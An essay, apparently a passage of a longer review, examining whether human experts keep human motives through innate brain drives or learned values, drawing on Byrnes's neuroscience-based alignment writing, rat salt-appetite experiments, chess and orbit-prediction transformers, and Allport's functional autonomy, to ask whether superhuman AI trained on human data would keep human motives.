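# Why Human Experts Keep Human Motives: Innate Drives or Learned Values

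## The precedent of students who surpass their teachers

Experts learn most of what they know from other people. A mathematician may spend twenty years learning from teachers, textbooks and other people's proofs before proving something that none of those people knew, and still want ordinary human things, such as the respect of colleagues, time with friends and sometimes the embarrassment of a rival. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this as a precedent for large language models, the systems behind today's AI assistants. These models also learn from human examples, mostly text, and their developers hope to take them beyond what any human can do. If people can surpass their teachers and keep their human motives, perhaps these models can too.

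In this debate, "human motives" means everything people want for its own sake, including spite and status as well as affection, curiosity and fairness. A system with human motives might not be kind, but it would at least be familiar. The hope is that it would also be easier to live with than a very capable system that wanted something no person has ever wanted.

Critics reply that schooling has little to do with why experts keep human motives. They argue that genes build a brain that finds company and status rewarding, that even the most accomplished experts still have such a brain, and that a computer has nothing like it.

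### The argument and its missing premise

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (the initials stand for artificial superintelligence), gives the precedent to a fictional Optimist. People, says the Optimist, mostly do what others have done before them, the best experts go one small step further, and language models can do both. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, disagrees with his Optimist. Spelled out, the argument runs:

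1. People learn from human examples.
2. Some of them come to exceed everyone they learned from.
3. Their motives stay human all the same.
4. So an AI system that learns from human examples could also exceed its sources and keep human motives.

The online essay *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* similarly argues that human-level models trained to simulate people will by default behave about as well or as badly as people do, selfishness included. The precedent involves a stronger claim, because it concerns systems that have surpassed human level.

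Few critics dispute the first three steps, though the third is an empirical claim that studies of gifted people can check. The fourth does not follow from them without an unstated premise, which is that experts' motives stay human because of what they learned from other people, or because of something else that the AI system will share. Critics dispute that premise. Experts who surpass their teachers also keep getting hungry, but hunger comes with the body, so nobody infers that a language model will get hungry if it reads enough. The dispute is over whether wanting affection or caring about fairness comes with the body, as hunger does, or is learned from other people, as a French accent is.

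The missing premise matters most when the student surpasses its teachers. Until then, an imitator can copy what its teachers want along with what they do, but after that it has no example to follow. A participant in the discussion of *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* observes that humans who set out to make themselves superintelligent would also have no kind, superintelligent, humanlike being to copy. Another replies that how the growth happens matters, and that heavy training on problems with checkable answers differs too much from human learning for a model's character to survive as a person's would.

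### Going beyond the examples

It is natural to doubt that a system that learns only from people can exceed them, because language models start by learning to predict human text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple task teaches so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs the method of long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants, it needs some model of David's desires. Human motives thus enter pretraining as things to predict, which is the best support the optimist has,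 but this does not settle whether the system also acquires those motives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to be disastrous, argue that an AI trained only on human data can surpass humans. Their example in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. Johannes Kepler later found in those records that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe had never discovered, and Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation followed. An AI system could be given no text later than 1601 and trained to predict the next position of Mars that Brahe will write down. Training strengthens whatever parts of the system predict best, and the best predictor is one that has learned how planets move. The system can therefore learn more than Brahe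 knew, because he recorded the behaviour of something he did not understand. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, had made much the same point about cycles hidden in astronomical records, but found little evidence at the time that models surpassed people in practice.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) have since run something close to the Brahe experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models, on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formula was nonsensical and different for each of five samples of solar systems, whereas a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities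 yielded Newton's law every time.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to design choices. The earlier model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added some noise during training. They found that a network given the last hundred positions encoded the dimensions of an ellipse, much as Kepler would have described the orbit. The network encoded the force precisely only when they restricted it to the last two positions. Their method shows that one can read the force from the network's internal state, but not that the network could state the law. The Keplerian version also made better long-range predictions. So the Brahe example holds in principle, but pressure to predict does not by itself determine which account of the planets a network will form. Likewise,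 a network may predict what people do very well by encoding something other than their motives.

A student can surpass its teachers simply by making fewer of their mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in the data. It did so with low-temperature sampling, which means that it nearly always played the move it rated most probable instead of drawing moves in proportion to their probabilities. Players blunder in different ways, so the most probable move is often better than the one a given player would have made. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising. They distinguish it from skill selection, in which a model draws on whichever source is good at the given problem, and from skill generalization, in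 which it reaches answers that none of its sources had.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo trained extensively on human games and came to play better than the best humans. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained only by playing against itself and became stronger still. The two programs both help and hurt the optimist's case. They confirm that human examples set no upper limit on skill. But AlphaGo had also practised against itself, with a reward for winning, and its aim came from that reward. It learned moves from the human games without picking up anything else the human players cared about.

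### Rewards, in machines and in brains

That self-play uses reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. The reward function is the rule that sets the reward for each outcome. For Go, it can be just one point for a win and minus one for a loss. Language models go through something similar after pretraining, when developers reinforce answers they judge helpful and accurate and discourage harmful ones.

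In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes applies the same vocabulary to people. He treats the brain as having its own reward function, with dozens of entries such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". In this vocabulary, an innate drive is a tendency, built by genes, to find something rewarding or unpleasant without having learned to. The brain signal it produces, which trains behaviour, is a primary reward. Sugar gives a newborn baby a primary reward, whereas a banknote becomes rewarding only through its association with what money buys. A learned value is something that a person or an AI system cares about because of experience, teaching or culture.

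Byrnes holds that the brain's primary rewards include some for being liked and approved of, and that an AI agent built on reinforcement learning will have no such rewards unless its programmers write them into the reward function, which nobody yet knows how to do. He says language models show some of the behaviour these rewards produce because they copy people who have them, but he declines to say whether that behaviour would persist in far more powerful models.

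The common, looser form of the objection, that evolution gave humans their motives while AI systems get theirs from training, is wrong about humans. No gene encodes a wish to win the Fields Medal or to keep in touch with a particular friend. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research centre CHAI of work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, describes how the wish to keep in touch might form. A friend smiles, the reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit. After enough repetitions, the person has a lasting inclination to keep up the friendship. This is training in much the sense an engineer would use the word, and it continues throughout life.

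The human brain and a language model are both trained systems, but their rewards and data differ. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, Adam Marblestone divides the design of a learning system into architecture, learning rules and training signals. He suggests that evolution gave the brain many highly specific signals, each of which might train a different part of the cortex. A language model gets one general signal, the accuracy of its predictions, and later a set of rewards its developers choose.

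The data differ too, although both cases are called "learning from examples." A language model that has predicted the next word needs no further step to produce it, but a child who can predict what her mother will say must still work out how to move her tongue and larynx to say it, and must want to. Byrnes concludes that humans never learn by imitation in the way language models do. If he is right, the first premise of the precedent combines two different processes, and the human student needs a motive to imitate before imitation can supply any other motives.

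### How much the drives are supposed to do

On its strongest reading, the claim that innate drives keep people human means that drives fix what people want for its own sake, and teachers add only skills and opinions. The precedent would then be worthless as evidence about AI, because the experts' education would have contributed nothing to their motives. Human variety counts against this reading. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* doubts that values are so built in, because one species has produced both the Jains, whose religion forbids harming even insects, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan. A defender could answer that both peoples wanted the approval of their own kind and had learned different ways to earn it, and the example alone cannot rule that out.

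The claim that drives limit the range of human motives, and that experience determines where in that range a person ends up, is easier to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares take roughly this position in *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?* They write that some children learn to be cruel and others kind, and that the human brain leans towards both. They also cite the Soviet Union's failure to raise a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man, but they give the case only a few lines, and the failure may owe as much to Soviet methods as to human nature. If the claim is right, a system trained on human text might start within the human range but have nothing to keep it there once it moves past its examples.

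Innate drives may also be only one of several causes of human motives. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which he calls speculative, Beren Millidge describes values as mainly concepts that people learn through language, with low-level reward helping to tie them to behaviour. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, discusses proposed innate learning biases and emotional mechanisms that let people absorb their culture's values quickly, so that the innate part exists to make the learned part possible. If drives are one cause among several, a system without them would lack one support for human motives but might keep others. How far the precedent applies to such a system would depend on how well the remaining causes can sustain those motives without the drives.

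### Why more experts would not help

The example of Newton, or of ten thousand living scientists, cannot decide between these claims, because nearly every expert has the ordinary human circuitry and also grew up among people. Hypothesis D is that innate drives keep motives human, and hypothesis L is that learning from other people does. Both predict that an expert with a normal brain and a normal childhood will have human motives, so the ratio P(human motives | D) / P(human motives | L) is close to 1. By Bayes' rule, evidence with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds between two hypotheses, however much of it one collects.

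Byrnes argues in reply to his Optimist that humanity as a whole has gone far more than one step beyond its examples. It invented language, science and industry without anyone to copy, using the same brain design it had in Pleistocene Africa. This extends the precedent to thousands of generations of students who surpassed their teachers. But all of those generations shared that brain design and grew up among humans, so we still can't tell whether innate drives or learned values kept their motives human.

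Social norms and institutional structures constrain experts, but Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that these do not constrain AI systems. A surgeon who cared nothing for patients would still face colleagues, courts and a licensing board, and might behave much like one who cared a great deal. The good conduct of experts is therefore weak evidence even about what the experts themselves want.

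Cases in which circuitry and upbringing vary independently could distinguish D from L. Some people grow up in ordinary families with brains that respond unusually to other people's distress. It would support L if they acquired ordinary affections anyway, and D if even careful parents could not instil them. Other people have ordinary brains but grow up in cultures that teach very different things, or in orphanages that teach very little. Language models learn from an enormous quantity of human text but have none of the circuitry. None of these cases fully isolates the effect of circuitry or upbringing, because parents treat an unresponsive child differently, severe neglect changes the brain itself, and a language model differs from a person in many ways besides its lack of drives.

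## The view that innate drives keep human motives in place

Byrnes gives the most detailed account of how innate drives could keep an expert's motives human. He divides the brain into a part that learns almost all its content during life and a part that genes largely wire up in advance. The second part supplies the rewards that train the first. Years of study greatly change what a mathematician knows but, on this account, barely change the part of her brain that supplies her rewards.

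This view rests on the claim that, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "Brains aren't blank slates." In *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, they write that people live only among other people and so take for granted a great deal of complex behaviour that all humans share, including love, binocular vision, a sense of humour and a tendency to get angry when shoved. No parent teaches binocular vision, but that does not show that love arises in the same way. Showing that requires a mechanism, which Byrnes tries to provide.

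### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes's "learning subsystem" consists mainly of the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. It builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. In Asterisk, Marblestone compares it to an untrained artificial neural network, which could learn to drive a car as easily as to produce sentences. The cortex has much the same structure throughout, which suggests that what a region does depends more on its inputs and experience than on how it is built.

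The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, holds innate reflexes and the rules for issuing rewards. It also has its own crude senses. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene, and even before a baby's cortex has learned what a face looks like. Marblestone points out that evolution could not have relied on rewarding survival and reproduction directly, because those rewards would come too late to teach a young animal anything. The brain instead rewards things that tended to lead to them, such as food, warmth, play and exploration. Young squirrels attend to acorns, and human babies to faces and voices. He thinks these differences explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another, even though their learning subsystems have much the same design.

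It is well established that the hypothalamus and brainstem regulate hunger, thirst and body temperature, and that some dopamine neurons signal the gap between expected and actual reward. The idea that the whole brain divides into a part that learns and a part that steers is a hypothesis. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, defend it with evidence from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most types of neuron. The cortex repeats a few designs many times, as one would expect of general-purpose learning machinery. The deeper regions are collections of small circuits, each with its own specialised cells, and Chen and Macosko propose that these circuits encode innate drives and reflexes.

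Their review has not been peer reviewed, and the variety of cells also fits other explanations. Swallowing, one of their own examples of a task that needs specialised circuitry, coordinates dozens of muscles while keeping food out of the airway. A brainstem might need many cell types for such tasks and relatively few for motives.

Experiments that activate circuits give more direct evidence about motives. Chen and Macosko report that stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering regions of rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation. They also cite a few human patients who felt despair, shame or extreme generosity during stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. Marblestone adds work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal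 to seek company. This is good evidence that these regions contribute to at least one social motive in mice. The human cases show that activity there can cause a social emotion, but not what triggers the emotion in ordinary life.

Although the steering subsystem is described as hardwired, puberty, body fat and an animal's rank can all change the relative strength of its drives. Chen and Macosko liken this to updating the variables in a program, in contrast to the wholesale retraining that happens in the cortex. A mathematician's drives may therefore differ in strength at sixty from what they were at sixteen, but the theory requires that she still have the same set of drives.

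### How a drive can respond to an idea

Innate drives that evolved long before universities existed must somehow respond to academic reputation. Marblestone gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague whose work he admires. The shame comes largely from a negative reward that the steering subsystem produces, but nothing in that subsystem represents a colleague, admiration, or science. Those concepts form in the learning subsystem during a person's life, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them.

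Byrnes proposes a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. Suppose a toddler's steering subsystem reacts to an angry face. An assessor learns to predict that reaction using input from many neurons in the learning subsystem. The connections that help it predict grow stronger and the rest fade. At first it may respond only to a raised voice. Later it responds to the thought that somebody is about to be angry, and in adulthood perhaps to the thought that a respected colleague has noticed an error. The steering subsystem still has no concept of a colleague, but the assessor's prediction is enough to trigger the reaction.

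Byrnes's best-developed example is laughter. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in a play fight. Researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats. A baby laughs at tickling and peekaboo. As the child grows, the relevant assessor learns to recognise more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, until a social blunder in a film can trigger the same response.

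The theory also has to explain why these extended reactions last. Byrnes uses the example of a large spider in *Social drives 1* (2025). Genes can build a crude detector for a visible spider, but not for one that a person merely knows is nearby. If the unpleasant signal depended on sight alone, a person could stop it by closing his eyes, and his brain would soon learn not to worry about unseen spiders. With an assessor, the thought of the spider triggers a real negative reward, so the brain keeps treating unseen spiders as bad. The same mechanism would explain why someone can enjoy a compliment an hour later, when he realizes it was one.

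Songbirds provide the best evidence that a brain can reward itself by reference to something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song or strays further from it, and these corrective signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. The reward depends on a comparison with a memory, which no simple innate detector could make. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of the brain centre where the flies form associations, which at least suggests that a brain can train many separate predictors. Neither finding identifies a Thought Assessor in humans. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, writes in Asterisk that its details are far from validated.

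### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes attributes much of human social life to a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the compassion / spite circuit. It produces rewards in response to how another person seems to feel. The effect depends on whether the brain is treating that person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the person is also thinking about the one whose brain it is. *Social drives 1* combines the two distinctions to get four kinds of reward:

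| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend or idol** | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Half of the motives in the table are unkind, which fits the sense of "human motives" in this debate. Even Sympathy Reward can lead a person to ignore a friend's suffering, because it makes the suffering unpleasant to think about. The person can relieve that unpleasantness by helping the friend or by thinking about something else. Byrnes asks why anyone keeps paying attention to the suffering. Part of his answer is that Approval Reward makes people enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate, because others would admire them for it.

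Approval Reward is the more important of the two for the question about experts. It fires most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. A man feels good if Zoe seems pleased with what he is doing and bad if she seems displeased. Through the assessors, the reward then spreads to occasions when Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that this makes people pursue credit and status, and take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching. He even says that the desires people endorse in themselves are roughly those that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read minds.

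He thinks an ordinary reward for good behaviour would not have this effect. If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed her robot following the rules, the robot would come to want to be noticed following them, and would have no other reason to care about the rules. The human reward system responds to a person's own thoughts, so a shameful plan can feel bad before anyone else could know about it.

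The two names are hard to dispute as descriptions of everyday experience, since most people do want their friends to be happy and to think well of them. The circuit is less certain. Byrnes calls its cell groups hypothesised and says that nobody has worked out all the details of Approval Reward in humans. He also concedes that two, three or seven circuits could just as well produce the behaviour he explains with one. He uses the names for clusters of situations in which the brain issues reward, so they could remain useful even if his proposed anatomy turned out to be wrong.

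It would weaken the innate-drive view more if children could learn to value approval without any innate reward for it. Adults control a small child's food, comfort and freedom to move about, so a child who learns to influence what adults think of her will get more of nearly everything. She might come to value approval for that reason alone and continue to value it for life. Observing ordinary childhoods will not show which explanation is correct.

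### Why people copy one another

Schooling depends on imitation, and Byrnes holds that imitation depends on drives. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives the example of someone with no social drives who sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. She learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that people who stand there get it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. She learns nothing about what ought to be, so she won't want to join the queue unless she already likes ice cream, in which case she has learned how to get some. She may still understand Ahmed's state of mind perfectly well. Byrnes adds that hunters also work out what their prey is thinking, and this doesn't make them want what the prey wants.

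An ordinary onlooker, by contrast, may feel sorry for Ahmed because he looks sad, or decide that only losers queue at that window. Her social drives attach a feeling to what she sees, and that feeling can turn into a wish or an aversion. Byrnes says she is more likely to try skateboarding if someone she admires takes it up, and less likely if it is someone she despises. A mechanism that simply converted what people see into what they do would not produce this difference.

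If this is right, taught motives depend partly on innate ones, so the two are harder to separate than they seem. A student picks up her supervisor's taste in problems partly because she admires the supervisor and wants the supervisor's respect. Her new taste is a value learned through teaching and example, but without the innate drives the lessons would have given her only information. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?* that a little kindness and a few lectures about the golden rule will not give an AI system human morality. Language models complicate this conclusion because Byrnes himself thinks they imitate people without needing any wish to.

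His claim about humans is difficult to test as he states it. He says that the motive to imitate may be conscious or unconscious, direct or indirect, but always comes from reward in the end. If a child copies a stranger's pointless gesture, a defender can always suppose that some unobserved reward was responsible. Testing the claim would require measuring the reward separately from the copying, as the songbird researchers did when they recorded dopamine neurons during practice. Their results partly support him, since copying did go along with a reward signal. But the signal tracked how well the song matched the tutor's, and a reward for accurate copying differs from a reward for being liked. A child with an innate reward for accurate copying could adopt much of what she saw around her, whether or not she cared for the people she copied.

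### Rewards that continue for life

To explain why an expert keeps human motives after surpassing her teachers, Byrnes points out that the brain never stops learning. For him, a desire is a learned concept that has come to seem good because it was active just before a reward. In *Social drives 1* he argues that a desire lasts only as long as it captures a real pattern in the reward function. When it stops predicting reward, the brain unlearns it. Teachers alone therefore can't maintain a desire they started.

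Byrnes imagines a group of mathematicians shut in a building, who keep making discoveries. They get no new examples from outside to copy, so something inside the building must be producing the new mathematics and sorting the good ideas from the bad. On his theory, each mathematician's brain does this by reinforcement learning. She pursues promising ideas because they feel good and drops dull ones because they feel bad. The signals that ultimately train these judgements come from the same steering subsystem that trained her judgements at school. Even if she reaches a theorem that none of her teachers could have understood, she will still want to impress her colleagues with it.

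The mathematicians in the building get no new examples from outside, but they still have each other, along with the praise, rivalry and shared standards they brought in. The case is a good illustration of discovery without outside teaching, but it provides little evidence about what a mind would want after years without human company.

Knowledge alone does not seem to remove drives. A nutritionist who knows what cake does to the body may still enjoy it. Chen and Macosko describe the same persistence in caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day. The plants they eat respond to temperature, so climate change has put the two out of step, yet the caribou still migrate at the same day length. Humans likewise still crave calorie-dense food and social approval in a world of processed sugar and social media. These examples favor Byrnes's view, because a drive that persists even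 when it has become harmful should also persist through expert training.

A simple calculation shows why lifelong reward could matter so much. Let V be how strongly a person values some activity, and let r be the reward she actually gets from it on each occasion. After each occasion her brain moves the value a tenth of the way towards the reward:

V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a teacher has persuaded a student to value an activity at V = 1, but the student's own reward system gives nothing for it, so r = 0. V falls to 0.9 after one trial, 0.81 after two, and 0.9²², or about 0.10, after 22, by which point the value she was taught has almost disappeared.

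Now suppose the activity does bring an innate reward, with r = 0.8. One student starts with a value of 0 because nobody told her about it, and another starts at 1 because an enthusiastic teacher oversold it. After 22 trials their values are about 0.72 and 0.82. The gap has shrunk from 1 to about 0.1 because each trial removes a tenth of the remaining difference. The teacher controlled only the starting value, and with enough trials that makes no practical difference. If experts' values work like this, any value that was taught but not supported by a drive should have disappeared long before they reached the top of their fields.

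The model makes this conclusion look easier than it is. It updates a value only when the person acts on it, and people avoid what they dislike. A boy who learned from his parents to fear dogs may avoid them for fifty years and never have the pleasant encounters that would correct his fear. The rule also doesn't allow for relapse, although Pavlov found that extinguished responses in his dogs could return after a rest.

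Setting r to 0 for a taught value also assumes that none of the reward comes from the teaching, which is the point in dispute. In Byrnes's own theory, much of the reward for an adult's activities is approval, and what earns approval varies between communities. A monastery and a trading floor might both supply r = 0.8 for quite different conduct, and those who think human values are mostly learned can cite this as evidence.

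### The salt experiment

The update rule has another defect, and this one supports Byrnes's view. The rule lets values change only gradually, through experience, but Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* that animals' values can change instantly.

They worked with 12 female rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the test chamber wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered salt water into the rat's mouth. The solution was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as the sea, and the rats found it disgusting. Sugar water followed another lever with a different sound, and nothing followed a third. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the opposite wall when the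 salt lever appeared.

One night Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the bodily signals of severe sodium deficiency. None of the rats had been in that state before. The next day they presented the levers without any salt water, so that the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and gnawed it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. When the salt water came, signs of enjoyment such as licking the paws were 40 times as frequent as before. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, the rats partly returned to avoiding the salt lever.

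The update rule gets this wrong. If the salt water has a reward of −1, the value of the lever is about −0.995 after 50 trials. If the reward then changes to +1, the value is still −0.995 when the lever next appears, and the rat would need seven pleasant tastes to raise it above zero, whereas the real rats needed none. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's attraction at each encounter by combining what the animal has learned with its present bodily state. They use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, a 2009 paper by Zhang, Berridge and others, which adds log κ to the learned value, where κ represents the state of the body. In the state in which the animal was trained, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −1, any κ above about 2.7 makes the cue attractive, assuming natural logarithms and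 ignoring later rewards.

The experiment used only twelve animals, but the change was large and nearly all of them showed it. Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White (2005) let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and plain water in another on alternate days. When neither compartment contained liquid, sodium-deprived rats preferred the one where they had tasted salt, and normal rats preferred the other. Reversing the two groups' states reversed their preferences.

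In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) explains the result with his own theory. In his account, the rats' learning subsystems had learned to predict salt from the lever, and they made that prediction whether or not the rats were short of salt. The steering subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, so once the drugs had changed the state of the body, it responded to the same prediction with a positive signal. The experiment comes close to isolating an innate contribution, since no rat had ever had a chance to learn that salt could be pleasant. But the drive also depended on learning, because without the 50 pairings a salt-starved rat would not have associated the lever with salt.

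Salt appetite differs considerably from social motives. Specialised receptors detect the taste of salt, and known hormones signal to the brain when the body lacks it. Nobody has found a hormone that signals a shortage of professional esteem. The mechanism behind salt appetite may not even be typical of bodily drives. In another 21 rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the lever and the salt hunger together produced large increases in activity in the reward system, including the nucleus accumbens, where dopamine plays a large part in motivation. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors there changed water intake but not salt appetite. It concludes that the motivation for salt does not need dopamine in that region and that other kinds of motivation might. The two findings do not contradict each other, because one experiment measured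 the pull of a cue and the other measured the appetite itself. They do, however, make salt appetite a doubtful model for the wish to be admired.

Timing also matters. The lever was out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as it withdrew. When rats have to work for a more distant reward, a drive often doesn't affect the work. Byrnes describes experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they still pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. In a related study, rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but seldom opened the flap to the food, so a few steps and a few seconds were enough to keep the drive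 from affecting the lever press.

Byrnes's explanation is that innate drives respond to predictions that fade quickly with delay and distraction. General expectations of value extend over much longer delays, but the brain has to learn them from past reward. A mathematician who checks a lemma for a paper that may bring her recognition in three years is in the same position as the rat at the lever, but with a far longer delay. An instant reversal like the one in the salt experiment can't explain why she keeps working. If her drives govern such work at all, they must either have trained her expectations over many years or be rewarding her along the way.

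Byrnes believes that innate drives do reward people as they work toward a distant goal. In *6 reasons*, he gives the example of an eighteen-year-old who signs up for chemistry because he plans to be a doctor in fifteen years. The student has never been a doctor, so no past reward for being one can explain his choice. Byrnes thinks the motive is almost always an immediate Approval Reward, the pride the student feels when he tells his friends about the plan or imagines their reaction. This plausibly describes many students, but no experiment on human ambition yet matches the one on salt, in which researchers changed the state of a drive and watched a learned motive change with it.

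## The view that human values are mostly learned

A mathematician may have needed a teacher's praise to start working on hard problems, but twenty years later she may need only the problems themselves. If so, her drives explain how she came to mathematics, but what she has learned since then explains why she stays, and there is no need to look for a hidden reward that keeps her working. The best-known statement of this idea is *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), by the American psychologist Gordon Allport.

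### Motives that outlive the drives behind them

Allport was writing against psychologists who traced every adult interest to a few instincts. William McDougall, for example, derived the collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac, the philanthropist's generosity and a mother's care for her children from a single parental instinct. Allport accepted that adult motives begin in instincts or, more likely, in the bodily needs of infancy, but he argued that they no longer depend on those origins, just as a grown tree no longer depends on its seed. He wrote that "whatever drives, drives now" and called this independence functional autonomy.

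Allport's best examples come from work. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when neither his security nor anyone's praise depends on good work, and even when shoddy building is so common that high standards cost him money. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A student picks a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. Louis Pasteur forgot about food, sleep, health and family during long stretches of research, so Allport thought none of these could be the source of his devotion.

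These examples rule out less than Allport supposed. The workman may not need praise from his customers, but on Byrnes's theory people can feel the approval or disapproval of someone they only imagine. He might do clean work because he imagines how the man who trained him would disapprove of sloppy work. Pasteur's case is evidence against hunger as the source of his devotion to science, but few people would have proposed hunger, and the case doesn't rule out ambition or curiosity.

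Allport also cited experiments. W. C. Olson painted rats' ears twice, four days apart, with collodion, a solution that dries to a film, which made the rats scratch and clean them. A month after the first treatment, a microscope showed no trace of irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal. Factory workers who had sped up for a bonus kept to the faster pace after the bonus ended. Behaviour can evidently outlast its original cause by weeks. However, a career lasts for decades, and a rat's scratching habit is hardly a value.

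The standard objection is that habits fade when nothing rewards them. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell stops if food no longer follows the bell, and Allport conceded this. He replied that a single event can leave a person with a lifelong motive, as when one accident produces a phobia. But phobias are a poor model for craftsmanship, because someone with a phobia avoids the experiences that would correct it. The workman acts on his standards every day, so they would have many chances to fade if they went unrewarded.

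McDougall asked why, if habits can become drives, the most practised habits do not become the strongest drives. People get dressed every day, for example, but do not long to do it. Allport had a better answer to this objection, which was that a skill is motivating in itself only until it is mastered. A toddler walks for the sake of walking and a novice driver is eager to drive, but the eagerness goes once the skill is automatic. Art and science never reach that stage because there is always another open problem, so interest in them need not fade.

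This fits experts well, but it weakens the claim that their motives have become independent of innate drives. If unfinished problems attract people whatever the subject, the attraction itself looks innate. Byrnes, for example, treats curiosity as a drive that rewards thoughts rather than outcomes. Allport may have shown that a scientist's motives can outlast the particular needs that led her into science, but not that they can last without any innate reward.

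Learned motives may also last because people protect them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says that he has always avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted. He also imagines the leader of a long campaign for nuclear disarmament turning down a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man wants the campaign to succeed, and the drug would remove his reason to work on it. In both cases an existing desire prevents the experience that would have changed it. Byrnes still thinks that learned desires usually don't get stuck, because a changed environment normally retrains them. But an established scientist chooses her own projects, colleagues and reading, so she chooses much of the experience that will train her values.

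### Values as concepts learned from a culture

Allport said little about where the content of adult motives comes from. Millidge attributes it to culture, and describes human values as mostly linguistic constructs. In his account, the cortex learns by prediction, much as a language model does. A child hears adults praise honesty, condemn cheats and argue about what is fair. To predict what they will say next, her brain forms concepts of honesty, cheating and fairness. These concepts become prominent because people talk about them so much and parents deliberately teach them.

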